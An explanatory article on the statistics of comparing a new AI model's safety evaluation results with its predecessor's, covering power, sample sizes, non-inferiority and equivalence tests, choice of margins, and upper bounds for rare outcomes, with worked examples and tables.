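# Statistical Design for Comparing Safety Evaluations of Successive AI Models

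## Comparing a new model with its predecessor: errors, power and sample size

Before an AI developer releases a new language model, its staff usually run safety evaluations, in which they give the model a fixed set of tasks or questions and count how often something unwanted happens. The obvious way to interpret this count is to compare it with the same count for the previous version of the model, the predecessor. Statistical design here means the choices an evaluator makes before testing so that the comparison can answer their question. The number of tasks needed depends on how small a change the evaluator needs to detect and how often they are willing to be wrong.

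### What the evaluations count

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, makes the usual distinction between capabilities, which are the tasks a model can complete, and propensities, which are the behaviours it may show while completing them. A capability evaluation might place the model in a simulated corporate network and count how often it completes an attack, while a propensity evaluation might send it a few hundred harmful requests and count how often it complies. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, includes offensive cyber skills and self-replication in its list of capabilities, and lawlessness and a tendency to use capabilities harmfully in its list of propensities.

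A harm rate from such a test means little by itself. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the rate depends not only on the model but also on how the testers elicit the behaviour, what they score as harmful, which attacker they assume and how they sample. A stricter scoring rule raises the rate even if the model stays the same. If the evaluator keeps these choices fixed and changes only the model, a change in the true rate reflects the model.

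*A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), from the AI developer Anthropic, states that scores "only make sense in relation to one another". That seems too strong for some safety tests, since a completed attack on a simulated network is informative whatever the previous model did. But absolute verdicts are hard to reach. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. A predecessor that people have used for months is a convenient reference point because its developer has some idea of what its score has meant in practice.

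### An example with 200 items

Suppose an evaluation consists of 200 harmful requests, called items, and each model attempts each item once. Each attempt is called a run. The predecessor complies with 20 requests (10%) and the new model complies with 28 (14%). The difference is the new model's rate of the unwanted outcome minus the predecessor's, which here is +4 percentage points. A positive difference means the new model did worse.

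The only evidence that the new model is worse therefore comes from eight items. Both counts would probably have been different if the evaluator had written another 200 requests of the same sort or put the same ones to the models again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, formalises this by treating the items as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary population of items. A model's score on an item is then its average over endless runs of that item plus a random deviation in the run that took place. Chance affects the results through both the choice of items and the runs. The evaluator wants to know the rate over the whole population but observes only the sample.

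The standard error measures the typical size of this luck. It is the standard deviation that the observed rate would show if the evaluator repeated the entire exercise many times. For a yes-or-no outcome, with one run on each of n independent items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate. (Independence means that the result on one item carries no information about the luck on another. Related items and repeated runs break this assumption, and usually make the true standard error larger than the formula gives.) In the example:

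- predecessor: √(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) = 2.1 points
- new model: √(0.14 × 0.86 / 200) = 2.5 points
- difference: √(2.1² + 2.5²) = 3.2 points

The third figure is larger than the other two because both models contribute noise. It is an unpaired standard error, which treats the two sets of results as separate samples. If both models are tested on the same items, analyzing the item-by-item differences is often more precise.

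A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed difference to 1.96 above it. If an evaluator built intervals this way in many evaluations, about 95% of them would contain the true difference. Here the interval is 4 ± 6.4, or from −2.4 to +10.4 points. It includes zero, and the 400 answers are compatible with both a slight improvement and a 10-point increase, which would double the rate of compliance with harmful requests from one in ten to one in five.

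A hypothesis test turns this into a decision. The null hypothesis, which the evaluator rejects only on strong evidence, is that the true difference is zero. The alternative hypothesis is that the rates differ in either direction, which makes the test two-sided. The significance level, conventionally 5%, is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. At that level, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, or equivalently when the 95% interval excludes zero. The observed difference of 4 points is only 1.23 standard errors from zero. Two models with identical true rates would produce a difference at least that large about 22% of the time, so the evaluator does not reject the null hypothesis.

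People often over-interpret that outcome. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the tests the developer ran before release, puts the model's election integrity results slightly below those of its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, "but within the margin of error". That phrase normally means that a difference of zero fits the data. It doesn't specify how large a decline would also fit. In the 200-item example, a decline of up to ten points would.

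### Power and the factor of 2.8

Failing to find a difference is informative only if the test would probably have detected one. Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when there is a true difference of a given size. It depends on that size, so the evaluator has to specify a difference before calculating power. If the true rate is 10% for the old model and 14% for the new one, the 200-item test has a power of about 23%, so it would miss the worsening roughly three times in four. An observed difference has to exceed about 6.4 points to be significant, so whenever the test did detect the 4-point worsening, the observed difference would overstate it by more than half.

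It is usually more useful to fix the power and calculate the minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true difference that a design would detect with that power, by convention 80%. For a two-sided 5% test, it is about 2.8 standard errors. The observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would fall below that threshold half the time, so the power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The minimum detectable difference is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

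For the example, 2.8 × 3.2 gives about 9 points, though the exact figure is nearer 10 because the new model's standard error grows as its rate rises. With 200 items per model, an evaluator can reliably detect a rise in compliance with harmful requests from 10% to about 20%, but not a much smaller rise.

More items shrink the standard error, but only with the square root of their number, so halving the minimum detectable difference takes four times as many. With the variability that rates of 10% and 14% imply, and all items independent, the figures run as follows:

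| Items per model | Standard error of the difference (points) | Minimum detectable difference (points) | Power if the true difference is 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.2 | 9.1 | 23% |
| 400 | 2.3 | 6.4 | 41% |
| 800 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 69% |
| 1,033 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 1,600 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 94% |

The general formula is n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ², where δ is the difference the evaluator wants to detect and V is the variance that one item contributes to the comparison. For two unpaired yes-or-no rates, V is the sum of p(1 − p) for the two models. Miller works through a case with V = 1/9, which describes two models whose item scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and correlate at 0.5. Detecting a difference of 3 points then takes 969 items, and he concludes that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000. He notes that his inputs are invented, though he thinks they are reasonable.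 In another of his cases, with 198 items and one answer per item from each model, the minimum detectable difference is about 13 points. This is larger than the 9 points above, which came from almost the same number of items, mainly because his models score around 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest.

Published studies have similar minimum detectable differences. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of unsafe tool calls by AI agents, had about 252 results per model and condition and reports a minimum detectable difference of 10 to 13 percentage points. The true minimum is probably larger, because the 252 results include three correlated runs of each configuration, which the test treated as independent.

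*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) is a capability study in which models revised the software that connects them to a set of games. The average change over 27 independent series of revisions had a standard error of 2.29 points, so by the 2.8 rule the minimum detectable change was about 6.4 points (2.8 × 2.29). A calculation that allows for the small sample gives 6.7. Evaluating every version of the software ten times instead of once would have added about $145,000 to the cost, which partly explains why evaluators accept large minimum detectable differences.

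No formula supplies δ, so evaluators have to choose it. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), the researchers recorded their choice during planning. They wanted an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 57% from one of 50%, which they calculated would require 796 observations per condition. They treated that number as a rough benchmark because the calculation assumed independent observations. Since they stated δ, anyone reading a null result from that study knows which difference it had a good chance of finding. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a null result is reassuring or uninformative.

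The conventional error rates may also be a poor fit for safety comparisons. With a 5% significance level and 80% power, the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none, and a 20% chance of missing a change of the size that matters. This suits a scientist who wants to avoid false discoveries. In a safety comparison, missing a worsening is often the more serious mistake, and an evaluator can swap the two rates if the budget allows.

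### Whether the model changed, and whether it is acceptable

All of the above concerns whether the rate changed. A developer deciding on a release also has to judge whether the new model is acceptable, and people often treat these as the same question. With 20,000 independent items per model, a rise from 10% to 11% is more than three standard errors and therefore statistically significant, yet a developer might reasonably tolerate it. With 200 items per model, a true rise from 10% to 18% would go undetected more than a third of the time, and few people would call that rise acceptable. A new model can also improve on its predecessor and still be too dangerous to release, if the predecessor was itself too dangerous.

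Kaur draws a related distinction between detecting a difference between two models and putting an upper bound on one model's harm rate, and finds that the comparison is harder. She calculated the power of eight widely used test suites to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1%. Power ranged from 15% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59% for one of 2,100, and a two-sided test would need about 4,670 prompts per model to reach 80%. Several of these suites are large enough to give a useful bound for a single model at the 1% rate. A developer with a few hundred prompts may therefore be able to say that the harm rate is below some ceiling, but almost nothing about whether it has risen or fallen since the last version.

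A comparison can still help show that a new model is acceptable if an earlier model has already been judged acceptable. Under the European Commission's chapter, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model", which must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication or have passed a full risk assessment. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on general and risk-specific capability benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error", and the developer has to allow for measurement error with a sufficiently wide safety margin. With 200 items per model, the margin of error on the difference is 6.4 points, which is hard to call negligible. Meeting the condition properly means deciding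 in advance how much worsening would be tolerable and testing against that margin, rather than testing whether the difference is zero.

"No difference" is a plausible starting assumption for propensities, which can improve or worsen from one model to the next. In conversations of several turns, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 did better than Claude Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. The assumption is less plausible for dangerous capabilities, because developers train each model to be more capable than the last, and skill at coding or long tasks carries over to attacking networks. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation in its system card. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber evaluations when both ran without safeguards, while Opus 4.8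 generally did as well or better on harmful requests and related tests. Capability results do sometimes fall, though. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a commentary on the system card for two OpenAI models, notes that some of the biological test results slipped slightly. But hardly anyone believes beforehand that a new model's cyber capability equals its predecessor's. With enough items, a test of that hypothesis will reject it without helping the developer reach a decision.

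The decision depends on how much more capability is too much, which developers judge separately. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test for unwanted behaviour by the model itself. In a separate assessment, OpenAI places the model at its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that the numbers in Anthropic's biology assessments rise with each model, and that the company then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold without having made clear what number would have counted. If he is right, no sample size would fix the problem, because the evaluation has no stated difference to detect.

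## Why "no difference" cannot be planned for, and what a margin changes

A sample-size calculation needs a specific difference to detect, and the ordinary hypothesis test doesn't supply one. Its alternative hypothesis includes true differences of both 0.1 points and 30 points, although the smaller takes 90,000 times as many items to detect.

A developer who hopes to show that nothing has changed is in a worse position, because adding items does not make a significance test better at identifying two equal models. If the true difference is exactly zero, a two-sided 5% test rejects the null hypothesis 5% of the time. The significance level fixes that rate, so it is the same with 200 items as with 20,000.

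A small evaluation can easily produce a result of "no significant difference" when the models do differ. The test misses a worsening from 10% to 14% only 6% of the time with 1,600 items per model, but 77% of the time with 200 items and 91% with 50. A developer who wants to report "no significant difference" therefore has an incentive to run the smallest and noisiest evaluation that others will accept.

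The ordinary test cannot establish "no difference" because it can provide evidence against its null hypothesis but never for it (Campbell, 2022, *Equivalence testing for standardized effect sizes in linear regression*). *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, notes that a surprising number of papers in those fields are really claiming to match a baseline at lower cost, which the ordinary test cannot support.

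### The non-inferiority test

To fix this, the evaluator sets a margin, M, which is the largest worsening they will tolerate, and tries to rule out a worsening that large. The null hypothesis of a non-inferiority test is that the new model is worse by M or more, and the evaluator clears the model only on strong evidence against that hypothesis. Campbell and Lakens (2020), in *Can we disregard the whole model?*, describe this as reversing the question, because the evaluator tests whether the data can exclude an effect as large as the smallest one that matters.

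Let D be the observed difference, d the true difference and SE the standard error. The evaluator clears the new model if

D + 1.645 × SE < M.

The left-hand side is a one-sided 95% upper bound on the true difference. The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only one direction counts, and 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard errors below its centre. If the new model is worse by exactly M, the observed difference will be far enough below M to clear the model 5% of the time. If the model is worse by more than M, this happens less often, so the probability of wrongly clearing a model is at most 5%.

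In the 200-item example, the observed difference was 4 points, so the upper bound is 4 + 1.645 × 3.2, or about 9.3 points. With a margin of 4 points, the evaluator does not clear the new model. With a margin of 10 points they do, but choosing that margin means deciding in advance that a doubling of the rate would be tolerable.

The sample size follows in three steps:

- The test clears the model when D is below M − 1.645 × SE.
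- D is centred on d, so for 80% power that cut-off must lie 0.84 standard errors above d: M − 1.645 × SE = d + 0.84 × SE.
- The standard error is √(V/n), where V is the variance per item, as before. Substituting it and solving for n gives n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × V / (M − d)².

For other error rates, the general formula is n = (z for false clearance + z for power)² × V / (M − d)². If both models run the same items, V is the variance of the item-by-item difference. For yes-or-no outcomes with one run per item, this equals the share of items on which the two models disagree, minus d². If two models each comply with 10% of requests and disagree on 8% of requests, V is 0.08, compared with 0.18 for separate samples, so pairing cuts the required number of items by more than half. Related items increase the required number, and *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a version of the test whose standard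 error allows for them.

With separate samples (V = 0.18), a margin of 4 points, 5% false clearance and 80% power, the formula gives:

| True difference (points) | Items per model |
|---|---|
| −2 (the new model is better) | 310 |
| 0 | 696 |
| +1 | 1,237 |
| +2 | 2,783 |
| +3 | 11,129 |
| +4 | no number is enough |

(The table holds V fixed. A worse model has a slightly larger variance, which adds up to 13% to the figures for positive differences.)

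The required number of items rises steeply as the true difference approaches the margin. Testing a model whose true difference is half the margin takes four times as many items as testing an unchanged one, and at three quarters of the margin it takes sixteen times as many. Wintermantel, Osterman and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment*, found almost the same growth in simulated field trials on honeybees, where the margin was a 10% reduction in colony size. For an 80% chance of clearing a pesticide, the trials needed 9 sites per group if it was harmless and about 34 if it shrank colonies by 5%.

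The planner therefore has to guess d as well as choose M. Campbell and Lakens calculate power for a true effect of zero, which is reasonable when nobody expects a change but too optimistic for something like a cyber evaluation, where a rise is normally expected. If the evaluator plans for zero and the true difference is +2 points, the 696 items give only a 34% chance of clearing the model, even though it is well within the margin. The formula also shows why nobody can demonstrate that a model is "no worse at all". That claim requires M to be zero, and then no amount of data will reliably clear an unchanged model, only one that is truly better.

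### Testing for change in both directions

An equivalence test rules out a large change in either direction. The evaluator tests two null hypotheses, that the true difference is +M or more and that it is −M or less, each with a one-sided test, and must reject both. Equivalently, as Campbell describes, the evaluator can calculate a 90% confidence interval and check that all of it lies between −M and +M. The interval is 90% because each end corresponds to a one-sided test at 5%. The true difference cannot be beyond both margins at once, so the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%.

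With the margin and variance above and a true difference of zero, an equivalence test needs 964 items per model instead of 696. Most safety comparisons don't need the extra items, because there is no need to rule out an improvement. An equivalence test is useful when a fall would also be a problem. For example, a sharp drop in a capability score may mean that something in the testing software has broken.

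Failing either test does not show that a model is worse. Wintermantel and colleagues recommend testing against the margin from both sides and choosing among three verdicts: low risk demonstrated, high risk demonstrated, and "high risk not excluded". A model can also be detectably worse and still pass. With 20,000 items per model, an observed rise from 10% to 11% has an upper bound of 1.5 points, well inside a 4-point margin.

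### Three release rules and one bad model

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares three rules for deciding whether to replace a model with an updated version. In its example, where higher scores are better, the true change is −0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. Under the sign convention used here, these become a true difference of +20 points, a margin of 5 points and a standard error of 10 points. The new model is worse by four times the margin, so releasing it would be a false clearance.

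| Rule | Clears the new model if | Largest observed difference it clears | Probability of false clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | D ≤ 5 | +5.0 | 6.7% |
| No detected harm | D − 16.4 ≤ 5 | +21.4 | 55.8% |
| Non-inferiority | D + 16.4 ≤ 5 | −11.4 | 0.083% |

The last two probabilities are the 0.558 and 0.00083 that Zhang and colleagues report, and the first follows from the same normal model. The second and third rules use the same data, margin and 5% level, and differ only in whether the evaluator subtracts the allowance for chance from the observed difference or adds it. Evaluators commonly release a model unless a two-sided 5% test against zero shows that it is significantly worse than its predecessor. Here, that practice clears the bad model 48% of the time, which is little better than the second rule.

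Noise affects the rules in opposite ways. The no-detected-harm rule clears this model 9% of the time if the standard error falls to 5 points and 81% of the time if it rises to 20 points, so a developer benefits from a noisy evaluation under that rule. The non-inferiority rule clears the model less than 1% of the time across this range.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated models with many groups of items, called slices, where the new model must stay within tolerance on every group. The new model was 2.2 points worse on one group, which exceeded the 2-point tolerance, and each group had 512 examples. The no-detected-harm rule released the model in 93% of trials with a single group and 99.7% with 32 groups. The rate rises because an evaluator running 32 tests for harm must require stronger evidence from each to keep the overall false-alarm rate down. The non-inferiority rule released the model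 in under 3% of trials in both cases. The percentages for the no-detected-harm rule partly reflect how close the model was to the limit, since a rule that permits 5% false alarms clears a model exactly at the limit about 95% of the time.

The stricter rule can reject every update when there are too few test examples. Zhang and colleagues applied a cautious version of it to small networks that classify handwritten digits, and it rejected every proposed update in all five runs. It did so again in a second experiment, where the fully retrained networks were slightly more accurate on average. They had about 36 test examples per digit and a tolerance of 3 points. With that many examples and a 5% error rate, the bound they used allows for chance errors of about 41 points, so no realistic update could have passed.

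Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Test?*, a glossary page for the company's product-testing software, advises new teams to start with the weaker rule, looking only for clear harm, and to adopt non-inferiority tests after a dozen or so experiments, when they know how much their metrics vary and what they would tolerate. Spotify has in mind problems such as slow-loading pages, which a team can fix the following week. The advice does not suit safety evaluations of a major release well, because a developer may run only a few comparisons a year and cannot always undo a mistake.

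### The two error rates change places

In the ordinary test, the significance level limits false alarms, and low power leads to missed worsenings. A non-inferiority test swaps these errors, so the significance level limits false clearances and low power leads to false alarms. With the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power, a model that is worse by exactly the margin has a 5% chance of being cleared, and an unchanged model has a 20% chance of being held back.

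With 696 items, a model passes the non-inferiority test above if the observed difference is below about 1.4 points. A one-sided test against zero at a 20% significance level would have the same cut-off. The cut-offs differ when the data are fewer or noisier than planned. The non-inferiority test then keeps the false clearance rate at 5% but holds back more good models, while the test against zero keeps the false alarm rate at 20% but clears more bad models.

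But 5% is only a convention, and others exist. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, an audit of models that choose among options supplied by software, uses 2.5% for non-inferiority. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) accepts 20% in its guidance on pesticides and bees. A more principled approach is to choose the rates that minimise the expected cost of a wrong decision:

expected cost = π × C₁ × (false clearance rate) + (1 − π) × C₂ × (false alarm rate)

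Here π is the prior probability that the new model is unacceptable, C₁ is the cost of clearing an unacceptable model, and C₂ is the cost of holding back an acceptable one. For a given number of items, the evaluator can reduce one error rate only by raising the other.

Suppose the evaluator has 400 items per model, which gives a standard error (SE) of about 2.1 points, and sets a margin (M) of 4 points. For simplicity, suppose also that the new model is either unchanged or exactly 4 points worse, that there is a one in five chance it is worse, and that a false clearance is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Weighting the severity of each error by the probability of the case in which it can occur gives a ratio of k = (0.2 × 10)/(0.8 × 1) = 2.5. The best cut-off for the observed difference is M/2 − (SE²/M) × ln k, or 2 − (4.5/4) × 0.92, which is about 1 point. If k were 1, the cut-off would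 be halfway between zero and the margin. A larger k lowers the cut-off and makes clearance harder.

| Rule | Clears if D is below (points) | False clearance | False alarm | Expected cost (one false alarm = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided 5% test against zero | 4.2 | 53% | 2.5% | 1.08 |
| Non-inferiority test at 5% | 0.5 | 5% | 40% | 0.42 |
| Cost-minimising cut-off | 1.0 | 8% | 32% | 0.41 |
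| Hold back every new model | – | 0% | 100% | 0.80 |

The conventional test against zero does worse here than skipping the evaluation and holding back every new model. The usual non-inferiority test comes within a few percent of the optimum, though that depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a false clearance were a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off would be −1.6 points. The evaluator would then clear only models that looked clearly better than the predecessor, and would hold back an unchanged model 78% of the time. In that situation, the sensible response is to add more items to the evaluation.

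People will disagree about π and about how bad each error is, and a two-point prior is crude because real differences can take any value. But the conventional error rates also imply a judgment about how much worse one error is than the other. If the two cases are equally likely, 5% false clearance and 20% false alarms are the best combination for the sample size only when a false clearance is about 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Few people who work on dangerous capabilities would defend that number. Brom argues that which error is worse is not a statistical question and has to be settled with whoever is accountable for the decision.

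### Where the margin comes from

One way to set a margin is to take a fraction of the distance between the predecessor's score and a danger threshold. If the predecessor completes 10% of a set of simulated attacks and the developer has decided that 30% would call for stronger safeguards, the distance is 20 points, and one fifth of that gives a margin of 4 points. The fraction should be small, partly because tolerated worsenings add up over successive versions. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study of image generators that grade their own output, similarly sets a margin at half the advantage of an established method over a weaker baseline. Basing the margin on a danger threshold requires a threshold in the units of the test, which developers often lack.

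For propensities, an evaluator can set the margin by estimating how much harm each percentage point of difference would cause. If users send a model a million harmful requests a month, and the evaluation's items resemble those requests, each point means 10,000 more harmful answers a month. If the developer could accept at most 20,000 more, the margin is 2 points. The same reasoning gives a tighter margin for requests about biological weapons than for requests to write insults, which seems right. The method's weakness is that it assumes the test items represent real use. It also hardly works for capabilities, where one successful attack may matter more than the average rate.

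Evaluators are often tempted to use a third method, setting the margin at whatever difference their budget can resolve. Brom, who is unusually open about doing this, uses a margin of 2 points "set by the resolution of the measurement, not by a cost". With 2,000 items and accuracy near 95%, each model's 95% interval extends about one point either way, and he takes 2 points as the smallest margin that a paired comparison could show. He preregistered the margin for one comparison and kept it for the later ones, and he tells readers for whom errors have serious consequences to use a smaller margin.

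This is a circular way to plan an evaluation, because the margin is supposed to determine the number of items, and here the number of items determines the margin. If the evaluator always sets the margin at 2.49 standard errors, an unchanged model passes 80% of the time with any number of items. At a rate of 10%, the margin would be 7.5 points with 200 items per model and 15 points with 50. In the second case, the evaluator would accept a rise from 10% to almost 25% because the evaluation was small. An evaluator with a fixed budget should instead calculate what the evaluation could rule out, then ask whether ruling it out would be useful. If not, the evaluator should say that the evaluation cannot answer the question.

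*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* includes "a known noise floor" among the acceptable grounds for a margin, along with service agreements and energy budgets. A noise floor justifies a margin only if it means natural variation in the thing being measured. EFSA, for example, based its 10% margin on how much honeybee colonies naturally vary in size, which doesn't depend on how many colonies a study includes. An evaluation's sampling error does depend on sample size, so it is not a basis for deciding how large a difference to tolerate.

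### The objection that margins are arbitrary

Many people dislike margins because someone has to make them up, and the literature partly supports this objection. Campbell cites earlier work that calls the choice of margin one of the "most difficult issues" in equivalence testing, and says that the people affected usually have no clear consensus on it. Precedents from other fields don't help much. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), an evaluation of a detection model, compares its margin with those of three clinical trials. One of them, CAP-IT, used a margin of 8 points to accept a lower dose and a shorter course of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. That number reflects a medical judgement about those children and gives no basis for deciding how much worse an AI model may become.

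However, an evaluator who refuses to choose a margin still uses one implicitly. In the 200-item example, an evaluator who clears every model that isn't significantly worse has a 5% chance of clearing a model that has worsened by about 12 points (1.96 + 1.645 = 3.6 standard errors), and a higher chance if it has worsened by less. The margin is therefore about 12 points in effect. Readers can criticise a margin more easily when it is stated.

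Evaluators can also check how much their verdicts depend on the choice of margin. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) compares compressed versions of coding models on 542 tasks with a margin of 3 points. This margin is below 5.2 points, the smallest gain from moving from a 3-billion- to a 7-billion-parameter model. The verdicts stay the same for any margin between 2.6 and 3.1 points, but that range is narrow, and they might not hold for a reader who would tolerate only 2 points. The simplest protection is to publish the upper bound on the difference, so that readers can apply their own margins.

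The evaluator must fix the margin before seeing the data, because someone who already knows that the upper bound is 6.1 points can clear the model by choosing a margin of 6.5. Developers may have reasons to do so. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a developer that has signed the EU's code does not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

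### Margins that move with the data

Some researchers define the margin in standard deviations, for example as half the standard deviation observed in the sample. Campbell points out that this makes the test invalid, because a hypothesis has to concern the true, unobserved quantities, and the observed standard deviation varies from sample to sample. To measure the effect on the error rate, he simulated two million datasets for each of 24 combinations of sample size and margin, with a nominal error rate of 5%. For margins of up to half a standard deviation, the actual error rate never exceeded 5.2%. The highest rate was 5.9%, with a margin of one standard deviation and 3,500 observations. With small samples, the error rate was below 5% and the test lost a little power.

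So the formal error is small. Yes-or-no outcomes have a bigger problem, which better estimates of the standard deviation would not fix. The standard deviation of such an outcome is √(p(1 − p)), so a margin of 0.2 standard deviations is 10 points when the predecessor's rate is 50%, 6 points when it is 10%, and 2 points when it is 1%. In the last case, the evaluator would be tolerating a tripling of the rate, from 1% to 3%, which would be obvious if the margin were stated in percentage points.

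A margin that depends on the standard error is much more harmful, because the standard error depends on how much data the evaluator collected. The image-generator study partly has this fault. Its margin can never fall below two standard errors of the original model's score, so noise determines the margin when the established method's advantage is small.

Wintermantel and colleagues describe the consequences of such a rule in pesticide regulation. Until recently, European regulators judged a pesticide's effect on bees with tests against "no effect", and counted a non-significant result in the pesticide's favour. In its 2013 guidance, EFSA asked for 80% power to detect a 7% reduction in colony size. An earlier review, which Wintermantel and colleagues cite, estimated that none of 63 studies of neonicotinoid insecticides had that much power, and that fewer than 27% could have detected a reduction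 of more than 35%.

In 2023, EFSA switched to a non-inferiority test with a margin of 10%. A group of risk assessors from the public and private sectors objected that harmless pesticides would often fail it. To allow for natural variation, they proposed measuring the reduction from the lower end of the control group's 90% confidence interval instead of the group's mean. To compare the two tests, Wintermantel and colleagues simulated 5,000 field studies for each setting, using the variation among untreated colonies in a real industry study.

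With 10 sites per group, the altered test cleared 48% of pesticides that shrank colonies by 12%, and 26% of those that shrank them by 15%. Even with 20 sites, it cleared more than 40% of the pesticides that shrank colonies by 12%. EFSA's test stayed below its nominal error rate of 20% in every case. Yet neither test was better at telling harmful pesticides from harmless ones. When the researchers lowered the altered test's nominal error rate to about 2%, it performed just like EFSA's test at 20%. The proposal had only relaxed the standard, and it relaxed it more when the control group was measured less precisely, so a company could improve its chances of passing by running a noisier trial.

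An AI evaluator makes the same mistake by accepting a new model because its score falls within the predecessor's error bars. With 200 items and a rate of 10%, the predecessor's 90% interval reaches 13.5%. If the evaluator allows a 4-point worsening from that upper limit, the real margin is 7.5 points. With 50 items, it would be 11 points.

The pesticide results come from simulations based on a single field study, so the exact percentages would differ elsewhere. But they suggest that a proper margin need not require more test sites. Meeting EFSA's old power requirement would have taken 41 sites per group. Under the new rule, a study would need 34 per group to clear a pesticide that shrinks colonies by 5%, and 9 to clear a harmless one.

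## Rare outcomes, small samples and fixed danger thresholds

The formulas so far estimate the standard error from the observed rate, so they understate the uncertainty when the unwanted outcome never occurs. If a model completes none of 50 simulated attacks, √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard error of zero, even though the model's true success rate could be above zero. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often face this problem, because realistic tasks are expensive to build and a model may fail all of the few dozen they have.

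### What a clean record rules out

Let p be the probability that the unwanted outcome occurs on one run. If the runs are independent, the probability that it never occurs in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it never occurs, the evaluator can rule out every value of p for which this probability is below 5%. The upper bound is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n.

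To claim with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 runs with no successes, because 0.99²⁹⁸ is just over 5% and 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under. Twenty such runs rule out only rates above 14%, and a claim of less than one in a thousand requires almost 3,000. One success in n runs raises the upper bound on the rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

A success rate below 1% may still be too high, because an attacker who can retry may not mind a low rate. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* makes this point and proposes reporting the expected cost per success. If one attempt in 100 works and each costs $20, a success costs $2,000 on average, which some attackers would pay.

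Simple repetition is a poor way to measure much lower rates on long tasks. If a model succeeds with probability p, it takes 1/p runs on average to see one success. According to *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods*, this could mean repeating a multi-hour task hundreds of thousands of times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead estimates the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from how the largest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries. Its forecasts covered up to 1,000 times more queries than the evaluators had tested.

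The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities. The 3/n rule is compatible with this claim because it bounds the model's success rate only for the prompts and tools tested, and someone may later find a better prompt.

### Testing one model against a threshold

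Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* generalises the zero-success bound into a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator chooses a safety threshold p₀ and observes k successes in n independent runs. The null hypothesis is that the true success rate is at least p₀. The p-value is the probability of k or fewer successes if the true rate were exactly p₀, and the evaluator concludes that the rate is below p₀ if the p-value is at most 5%. The calculation uses the binomial distribution directly, so it needs no normal approximation.

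Exact power comes from the same distribution. For a threshold of 1%, these are the smallest numbers of runs that allow a given number of successes:

| Runs | Successes allowed | Chance of clearing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of clearing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 32% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 39% |
| 1,182 | 6 | over 99% | 62% |
| 1,941 | 12 | over 99% | 82% |

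The familiar figure of 299 runs is therefore the minimum that could support the claim, but it is a poor choice for a model that sometimes succeeds. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the threshold, would fail the test more than three times in four. Adding runs can also lower power. With 472 runs the evaluator still cannot allow any successes, so a model with a true rate of 0.1% passes only 62% of the time, less often than with 299. With 473 runs the evaluator can allow one success, and the same model passes 92% of the time.

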